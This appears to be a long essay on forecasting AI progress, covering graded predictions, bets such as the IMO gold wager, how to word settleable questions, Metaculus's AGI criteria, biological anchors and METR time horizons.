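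They also argued about Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky had claimed that a small project could build an AI that improved itself until it outpaced the rest of the world. He had recently said that events had supported his side more than Hanson's. He was partly right, since Hanson had expected AI to be able to use Cyc, a hand-built database of common knowledge, well before it could learn from ordinary human writing, and language models proved him wrong. But Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI had become a business of billion-dollar projects, which made a takeover by nine people in a basement look even less likely than it had in 2008. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that teams of about ten could still lead the field. When OpenAI released GPT-4 ten months later, another user counted 290 names on its list of contributors, and Habryka accepted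 this as evidence against his view. Neither debater had written a question in 2008 that anyone could settle, so readers were still arguing about what each had predicted.

The strongest reply came from Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, who argued that a physicist can know Metaculus is wrong about one physics question without being better than its users at forecasting in general. Bensinger also passed on a point from Elizabeth van Nostrand, a LessWrong writer, that many of the most important problems don't suit precise forecasts, although precise forecasts are much harder to fake. Jotto999 answered that someone who disagrees with Metaculus on one question can draw their own curve for it in a few minutes and make it as wide as they like. That seems right to me. A curve from Yudkowsky would have shown how far he disagreed with the crowd, though nobody could have scored it for years.

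Jotto999 wanted people to practise on three-year questions in the meantime. Someone badly calibrated over three years is unlikely to do well over thirty, though good calibration over three years doesn't guarantee it over thirty. David Manheim, who later reviewed the post for LessWrong, agreed that expertise and argument are poor substitutes for tested forecasts, but thought the post had singled out Yudkowsky too much. He wrote that few people in the community had a substantial record, and that the community was still doing better than most.

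A month after Jotto999's post, Ben Garfinkel listed Yudkowsky's old predictions about technology in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel later explained that the examples came from old papers, blog posts and mailing lists he had read some years before, which had left him thinking that Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realised. He volunteered this because it bears on how representative the examples are, since a critic who picks the predictions can mislead readers just as a forecaster can.

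### Grading other people's predictions

Jessica Taylor, a LessWrong writer, collects public predictions about AI every year and grades the old ones. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she graded twelve that were due in 2025. She marked one as correct, a forecast by the AI critic Gary Marcus that no single system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks. She gave one partial credit and judged the other ten false, or nearly so. Nine of those ten had expected too much of AI. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In the tenth, Taylor herself had wrongly predicted that language models would keep failing at a certain kind of word puzzle.

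Taylor warns that her list is a convenience sample, and that people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to expect a lot from AI. Marking predictions true or false also works poorly for some that are stated as probabilities. One person on the list gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Taylor marked this "False", but a single miss at 60% is only weak evidence of poor forecasting.

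Luu instead graded a sceptic, Ed Zitron, a writer whom opponents of the AI industry often cite. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025. Luu left out claims that could not be disproved, and found Zitron wrong on nearly everything that had come due. Zitron expected too little from AI and its makers, while most of the people in Taylor's list expected too much. The direction of the errors depends heavily on whose predictions the grader collects, so neither list can show whether people in general overestimate AI.

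### The arithmetic of a bet

A bet helps hold forecasters to their predictions, because the two sides must agree on the wording before the event and the loser pays. Suppose A thinks an event is 60% likely and B thinks it is 20% likely. A pays B 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and expects to gain 60 − 40 = 20 cents on average. B puts up the other 60 cents and keeps the whole dollar if the event doesn't happen. B thinks that is 80% likely, and so expects to gain 80 − 60 = 20 cents on average.

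Suppose A thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening, B thinks it has a 20% chance, and B sells A a contract that pays $1 if it happens. Both expect to profit at any price between 20 and 60 cents. At 30 cents, A expects to gain 30 cents and B expects to gain 10. Their expected gains add up to 40 cents at any price, because their estimates are 40 points apart. Both can expect to profit only because they disagree, since every cent one wins comes from the other.

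The result is only weak evidence of who had the better estimate, and the loser's may have been better. If the event happens, an observer who began with equal trust in A and B should favour A by 3 to 1, because A gave it a 60% chance and B gave it 20%. If it doesn't happen, the observer should favour B by 2 to 1, because B gave that outcome 80% and A gave it 40%.

Bets on forecasts need careful wording. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person after inflation is at least 15% above its previous peak, not counting the most recent year. The odds imply a 20% probability that this will happen. Growth is measured from the peak so that a rebound from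 a recession doesn't count. The terms also count only humans as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population. Nobody holds the stakes, so for up to seven years each side must trust the other to pay if it loses.

Some bettors rely even more heavily on trust. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, agreed to pay Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, $5,000 if AI transforms the world economy in one of several ways by the end of 2044. Caplan also judges whether it plausibly has. By contrast, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet in which an outsider, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, would decide if the two sides could not agree.

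### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whether AI would advance in sudden jumps, as Yudkowsky expected, or more smoothly. They struggled to find something to bet on. Christiano offered a bet on fast economic growth, putting the chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045 at more than 25%. But Yudkowsky expected the world to end before such growth could show up in the statistics, so he could have won only shortly before the end.

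Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He put the chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They staked what Christiano called epistemic credit, based on the log score, instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16/8), or one bit, for having given the outcome twice Christiano's probability. If not, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit. Christiano noted that if Yudkowsky wanted more credit for winning, he should state a higher probability in advance.

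In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42, according to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025). Google DeepMind then also announced a gold medal, for solving the same five problems. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* called both medals unofficial because the companies had run the models on an approximation of the exam.

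Yudkowsky won in substance, though the wording of the bet was open to dispute. Early in the discussion he had talked about the capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano later asked that the bet and a Manifold market about it, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, count only an AI built before the contest. One commenter thought the OpenAI result did not yet meet the strict terms but was close to a win for Yudkowsky, and another thought it met Yudkowsky's version.

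Yudkowsky won, but he had given the event only a 16% chance, so he thought it probably wouldn't happen. One commenter on Christiano's post guessed that most people who worked in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would have given it a higher chance. Christiano conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question carefully, and withdrew the suggestion that readers should give the winner twice as much weight.

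The bet also didn't test the theories behind it very well. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. A slightly different set of problems could have produced a silver medal or a far more impressive gold. Christiano had foreseen this in 2022. He had raised his estimate from 4% to 8% because an AI with four contests to try was fairly likely to meet one that happened to suit it. He still gave less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and the AIs that won gold in 2025 didn't solve it.

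### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a LessWrong post gave more than a 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of effective altruism to sound the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, both AI forecasters, replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offering up to $1,000 against that view. They named seven milestones and bet that no more than one would happen in time.

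Four of the seven were scores on tests:

- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions
- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- more than 80% on the hardest programming problems in a set called APPS
- a gold medal at the IMO

The others were a training run that cost $1 billion or used more than 10³⁰ calculations, a robot that could load and unload a dishwasher at nearly human speed, and a self-driving Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

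They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and 3 to 1 in their own favour for 2030. One person took each bet. The taker of the 2030 bet staked $1,500 against $500, which made sense only for someone more than 75% sure that two milestones would be reached. One reader objected that the original post had given a probability of only about 30%. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so the post's author should consider them much more likely. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but at those odds it was worth making if his chance of winning was above 25%.

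In June 2022 Google's model Minerva scored over 50% on MATH, and Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning the 2026 bet to about half. He downloaded the problems and found that many were simple exercises. He conceded on 16 March 2023, and Besiroglu on 23 December 2023, two years before the first deadline. Barnett judged in hindsight that it had been a really bad bet, and was surprised that so few people had taken it. Others had made similar errors. The OpenAI researcher who announced the IMO gold recalled forecasting in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025, and thinking that everyone else was too optimistic.

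Barnett and Besiroglu had clearly underestimated how fast AI would improve at tests. About three years after they offered the bet, AI had passed the test and mathematics milestones, but not the dishwasher or Tesla ones. The bet did not settle whether the original post was right about danger, because, as Barnett pointed out, a model can do well on benchmarks long before it changes the economy. Besiroglu has since bet on the optimistic side, and Taylor's collection includes his 2025 wager that within five years AI will be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals.

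### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they are right, so the other side pays first. In January 2017, Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth then. The bet is still open.

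The bet shows little about how likely either man thinks the end of the world is. For Caplan it works like a loan that doubles in thirteen years, a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and he described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the world ends either. His objection is serious because a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate should do that instead, however likely the end seems.

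Yudkowsky's explanation for his bet with Caplan was partly a joke. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan had won every public bet he had made, and Yudkowsky wanted to use that luck to help humanity survive. He said that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about 2030. Other commenters questioned Caplan's perfect record. One said that he could bet ten people that the dollar would not suffer hyperinflation by 2030, win every time, and have nothing to boast about. Bettors can make their records look better by choosing easy bets, as forecasters can by choosing easy questions.

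Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that Greg Colburn has accepted the same terms, taking $250 now in exchange for $500 in 2030. Repaying double in under four years means paying interest of more than 19% a year above inflation. Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years.

If the world survives to 2030, Caplan will have gained $350 before inflation, but the result will count against only some pessimists. A forecaster who put the chance of extinction by then at 50% gave survival about half the probability that a forecaster who said 5% did. One who said 10% will have done almost as well as the one who said 5%, and may still be right about the following decade.

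## How is a claim about technology turned into a question that can be settled?

Since 2018 the investor Nathan Benaich has ended the yearly *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next twelve months, which he grades a year later. The October 2026 edition has nine, and the last is just "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), objects that Benaich gives no definition of AGI to grade it by. The other eight have conditions, and when one has several, Benaich grades it against all of them. Of the previous year's ten predictions, he marked two right, five partly right and three wrong.

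Lee compares this with a spring 2026 survey of LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey defined AGI as AI that outdoes the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date was 2050. The 23-year gap between Benaich and the panel may be a real disagreement, or Benaich may mean something easier by AGI.

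### From a claim to a question

The first step in settling a claim such as "AI will soon do research" is to find out what it means. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, interprets Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" as meaning AI that could advance AI development without human help, at a pace at least comparable to the pace with human labour. This is much clearer, but it is hard to check from outside, because while a lab still employs researchers, nobody can see how fast it would move without them.

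A question needs a measure that can be checked against public evidence, and it must state what the measure covers. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code within six months had a number and a date, but he had not said whose code. When the six months were up, he said it was true inside Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Pressed further, he said it was true on many teams but not everywhere, according to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*.

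To test the research claim, a question writer might ask, "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will NeurIPS accept for its main track a paper whose authors state that an AI system chose the topic, ran the experiments and wrote the text?" NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference, and its published programme would be the source for the answer. The writer still has to decide how to settle the question if a person corrected the grammar or supplied a list of topics, or if NeurIPS bans such papers.

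Even dates can be ambiguous. Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* originally had "by 2025" in its title, which changed to "by the end of 2025" in July 2024. AI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, which was too late on a strict reading of the old title.

Test conditions matter just as much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for one model on the same unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. If a question asked whether any AI would pass 90%, the answer could be yes or no depending on the software, unless the question's author had specified it beforehand.

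One way to avoid these problems is to ask what a named organisation will say. Metaculus had a question on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and it settled clearly as no. The same wording would have been harder to apply to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Someone would have had to decide whether his personal belief counted as a claim by OpenAI.

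Writing questions that can be settled takes work. In 2018 and 2019, Metaculus and the AI Index, a yearly report on trends in AI, ran structured interviews to learn what policy makers needed to know, then turned the answers into 100 questions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) records 2,700 predictions over the year, an average of 27 per question, and many of the questions had not yet been settled. Experts consulted for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) listed defining measures and improving conventions for questions and answers among the field's open problems. Six years later, Sarma and colleagues were still calling for standard question formats, partly because platforms define AGI so differently that their forecast dates are hard to compare.

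### Exact criteria and loose ones

The NeurIPS question could settle as yes without AI doing much research, if a lab submitted hundreds of machine-written papers and got one past an inattentive reviewer. It could also settle as no if the labs had handed nearly all their research to AI but published none of it. Extra rules can prevent some of these outcomes, but each one moves the question a little further from the original claim.

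Loose criteria stay closer to the claim but leave people unsure what they are betting on. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to settle as yes if industry experts agreed that it had happened. One user wanted to bet but rejected those terms because they considered industry experts biased. Events in September 2026 support that objection. Soon after Brockman's remarks, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that the field has no generally accepted test.

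Some forecasters describe an outcome in plain words and rely on a judge they trust to decide whether it happened. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists two tasks in each of five categories, one that AI was given about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one given about a 20% chance. The easier game task was to play Pokémon, or something similarly difficult, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training and only general-purpose supporting software. The forecaster then graded all ten tasks with a lot of help from AI models. Pairing the tasks shows roughly how far the forecaster expects AI to get by the end of the year. This method is an easy way for forecasters to learn from their own mistakes, but a poor basis for a bet with a stranger, who may not trust the judge.

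A remark in conversation can also become a question. In a LessWrong dialogue on AI timelines, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra asked whether the other participants would change their minds if an AI trained on some video games could quickly learn a new type. The Manifold market *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game* turned this into a question with a deadline of 2026, and required human-level play after an hour in the new game. It did not define how different a game must be to count as a new type.

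Some questions also can't be settled directly, however they are worded. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy. Forecasters can predict how the economy will do if the Democrats win, but a bad economy might be the reason they won, and nobody can rerun the election to find out. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying such causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

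### Metaculus's two questions about general AI

The best-known attempt to pin AGI down is a pair of questions. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020, and Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) on 23 August. To count as weakly general, a single system must do four things that a typical college graduate can do easily:

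- pass a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human, of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can use common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to
- match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
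- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game, so a bundle of specialised programs does not qualify.

The general AI question is harder. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, and average 90% on the MMLU exam questions with at least 75% in every subject. It must also solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS, and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the three ways to settle the question. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets every criterion, its developers can credibly state that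 it would, or the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. The answer is the date when the system's abilities first became public, so a ruling in 2029 could give a date in 2027.

The Decoder, an AI news site, reported Metaculus's median forecasts from 2023 and a year earlier. It also reported that the early 2020 forecast for weakly general AI gave a date about 25 years later than the 2023 forecast did. The other figures come from Metaculus's own pages.

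| When | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | not yet open |
| 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for weakly general AI and general AI moved closer by about 17 and 26 years, respectively. Since then, the weakly general AI date has moved 20 months later. The general AI date moved back to 2033 in late 2025, according to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, and then returned to 2030. Forecasters remain unsure. In the second half of 2026, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general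 AI.

The easier question was still open, although Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, argued in February 2026 that three of its four criteria had been met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. But those are three different models, and the question requires one model to meet all the criteria. The SAT criterion also limits the training data, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

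The Turing test is the most disputed of the four criteria. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong post, calls it the hardest because it is the only one with an opponent. Metaculus's administrators noted that Loebner judges had asked the chatbots Winograd questions, and interpreted the criterion to mean that a chatbot must fool reasonably well-informed judges, not just ordinary people in a casual chat.

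Metaculus's date for weakly general AI depends partly on when a system can play *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s, within 100 hours under set conditions. The game was a sensible choice in 2020, when it was a well-known obstacle for game-playing programs, but a lab now has little to gain from playing it under those conditions. The game was still part of the question in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. AGI Society notes that an internal model had generated the solution.

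The criteria could also be too weak. A company could train a language model specifically on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would arguably be a single system, but it would be far from what most people mean by general intelligence. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the general AI question would be met by something the market's creator would not call AGI. Very little play money was traded, so that figure is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable. No one knows how many of the roughly 1,900 forecasters on the general AI question read the criteria and how many answered the title.

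### The LessWrong thread of August 2020

In the month when Metaculus opened its general AI question, LessWrong hosted a thread for forecasts of when "human-level AGI" would arrive, but the thread did not define the term. Participants drew probability distributions in Elicit, a tool from the research organisation Ought, and posted them with their reasons. The organisers combined 14 of the distributions, weighted by the votes on each comment. The combined distribution had its median on 20 June 2047 and its peak in November 2033. The earliest individual median was in June 2030, and the latest was after 2100.

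The organisers concluded that the loose definition of AGI had worked surprisingly well, because people could use their own interpretations and show how they differed. Ethan Perez, an AI researcher, borrowed a definition from Metaculus, roughly a single model that can see, talk, act and reason. Another commenter forecast the first year of radical economic, technological or scientific progress. A third decided that AGI would never have arrived if separate AI services came to do most useful work and none of them was a broadly competent agent.

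The thread also changed some minds. Ben Pace, one of the organisers, first put 30% on humanity reaching a stable state in which nobody could build AGI on their own. A reader thought this far too optimistic, and Pace's second forecast gave a combined 15% to such a state and the collapse of civilisation. They could argue about this without agreeing on an exact definition of AGI because the disagreement was mostly about politics.

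However, the mixture fails as a forecast. One commenter, who worked on very large language models, defined AGI as a system that makes no silly mistakes and argued that ordinary computers could never achieve it. If the definition allowed silly mistakes, the same commenter would have roughly agreed with Perez, whose median was 2046. Changing the definition alone moved the commenter's answer from "probably never" to the middle of the century.

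The average of such answers isn't the probability of any particular event. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance that AI will pass certain tests by 2035, and another gives a 10% chance that it will transform the economy by then. The average is 30%, and if AI passes the tests but doesn't transform the economy, nobody can say whether 30% was a good forecast. The votes don't solve this, since they measure how much readers liked a comment. The organisers said they were sharing the combined numbers mostly out of curiosity, and that a good next step would be more agreement on what to forecast.

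So their conclusion holds for finding out why people disagree, which was one of the thread's aims, but not for learning who was right. The Metaculus question, despite its faults, has a rule that will eventually give its forecasters a score.

### Two flawed questions in a 2025 survey

Even a carefully worded question can become impossible to answer if the source it relies on changes. The AI Digest's survey for 2025 used OpenAI's own risk ratings, and one question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion, the danger that its models could manipulate people, from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, so the survey's organisers had to mark the question as not applicable, as Epoch AI explains.

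A fallback rule written in advance would have let forecasters know how the question would be settled, but every option had drawbacks. Settling at the last published rating would have rewarded people for guessing that OpenAI would drop the category, whatever they thought of the danger. An outside panel could have made its own rating, but that takes money and raises the problems of expert judgement again. The answer also depended on OpenAI's willingness to announce the danger, not just on the danger itself.

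The other flaw was in the background information. The survey asked forecasters to predict the combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. It gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of 2024 the true figure was about $6.4 billion.

Many forecasters wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the outdated figure on the page gives $14.1 billion, and tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure could have lowered their forecasts by about $5 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Forecasts based on the correct figure would still have been far too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

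A similar thing happened with SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The survey's organisers updated the listed best score from 55% to about 72% several weeks after opening the survey, and some people had already based their forecasts on the lower figure. If each baseline had been dated, forecasters would have known to check for a newer one.

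## How do forecasters put a date on a future technology?

Once a question has clear settlement criteria, forecasters usually estimate the date by looking at how long similar things took, extending a measured trend, or splitting the question into parts and estimating each one separately. Most AI timelines mix these methods.

### Base rates

A base rate is how often, or how quickly, something happened in comparable past cases. For example, Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release: the best systems get close to full marks, so their scores no longer show which is better. Someone forecasting when AI will master a test published this month could start with a date before the end of 2028, then adjust for anything unusual about the test. This assumes that the new test resembles the old ones, which may be wrong if its designers built it to last.

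Base rates are harder to use for something that has never happened. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a starting point. After n failures in a row, the probability of at least one success in the next m attempts is

m / (n + m + 1)

AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each of the 70 years since then counts as a failed attempt to build AGI, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 10/81, or about 12%, that someone will succeed in the next ten years. A forecaster who starts counting in 2012, when deep learning began to win image-recognition contests, has only 14 failures and gets 10/25, or 40%. The rule doesn't determine which starting date is right. It also gives a year in the 1970s, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026.

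### Extending a measured trend

Forecasters who have measurements of past progress can extend the trend to estimate a date. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes trend extrapolation as the most widely used statistical method and cites chess as its best success in AI. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and predicted that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov that year.

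Extending a trend line suited chess because people and programs are rated on the same scale, so Russell and Norvig knew what rating the line had to reach. Most other early AI forecasts were about machine intelligence in general, which has no agreed scale, and they were inaccurate.

Extrapolation also assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue. Gordon Moore noticed in the 1960s that the number of transistors on a chip was growing along a smooth curve. The semiconductor industry later wrote his curve into its official technology plan, so companies worked to keep the trend going. AI has no such plan, and its trends depend on how much companies spend and on what their researchers discover.

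### Biological anchors

When forecasters can't measure a technology directly, it helps to split the question into parts. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to report on when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. She reasoned that developers could build it once they could afford enough computation to train it. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations.

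Cotra's forecast had four parts:

1. The computation needed to train a human-level AI with the methods of 2020.
2. The price of computation, which falls as chips improve.
3. The amount of money that companies will spend on it.
4. Algorithmic progress, meaning how fast better methods reduce the computation needed.

The report takes its name from the first part, in which Cotra based her guesses about the computation required for human-level AI on biology. Several started from the computing capacity of the human brain, and differed in whether an AI would have to learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years. The highest estimated the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution, counting only nematode worms because other animals added too little to matter. Cotra weighted the guesses by how plausible she found them. The other three parts determine how fast "effective" computation grows,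 and human-level AI becomes affordable when it reaches the required amount. The median date was in the 2050s.

By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median forecast earlier, to 2040. In 2023, Tom Davidson published an extended version of the model that accounted for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's 2025 comparison of the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson were about right on spending and the price of computation. Leaving out the growing length of training runs was a smaller error. Their large error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year. It was about 200%, so the same computation could do three times as much each year as the year before. They expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year,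 but it grew 10.7-fold.

Simplified arithmetic shows why this mattered so much. Alexander puts the required increase in effective computation at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that takes 12 / log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years. At 10.7-fold growth, it takes about 12 years. Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress gives about 13 years, which accounts for most of the difference. The full model is more complicated, but when Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version, the median moved to 2030.

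Cotra's figure came mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. That is progress of about 68% a year. Large groups of researchers had been able to work directly on this narrow, well-defined test, so Cotra suspected that progress towards human-level AI would be slower and assumed a lower rate. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, so she should have adjusted the figure upwards.

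### How much hung on one number

The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist had already argued that Cotra's whole calculation amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue, because if it did, there would eventually be enough computation for almost any requirement. He added that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had said it was the part she had spent the least time on. He admired her for admitting this, but thought she had spent her time on the wrong parts.

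Alexander concludes that nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that an elaborate model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. The biological guesses attracted much of the criticism, but replacing them all with the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the result.

The model's range of likely dates was also too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the model used single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress, when it should have used ranges. Partly as a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely. Holden Karnofsky defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. However, bounds calculated from a fixed rate of progress are reliable only if that rate is accurate.

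Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's approach. He expected a new kind of AI to make her calculation irrelevant, and argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner. No such AI has appeared, but he was right to expect an earlier date than Cotra's.

Alexander's review is good evidence about the growth rates, which Epoch has measured, but weaker evidence that the corrected model is right, because he compares its 2030 date with other people's current forecasts, many of which rely on the same trends. The model also estimates only when someone could train such an AI. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* guesses that building it and seeing large economic effects could take up to four more years.

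### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task an AI completes at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. METR usually sets a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, and uses experts' estimates for tasks without reliable times.

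An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near 100% for very short tasks towards 0% for very long ones. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the probability of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures imply that k is about 0.81. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 94% chance on a five-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one.

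GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

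### From a horizon to a date

Forecasters use the horizon by choosing a length of task that would matter and calculating when the trend will reach it. The time this takes is

doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

Suppose the best AI had an 80% horizon of 3 hours in April 2026, and the target is a working year of 2,000 hours. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 667, or about 9.4 doublings. That takes about 38 months if it doubles every 4 months, and about 52 months if it doubles every 5.5 months. The table also includes a shorter target and a longer one.

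| Target at 80% success | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | March 2028 | December 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | June 2029 | August 2030 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 11.0 | December 2029 | April 2031 |

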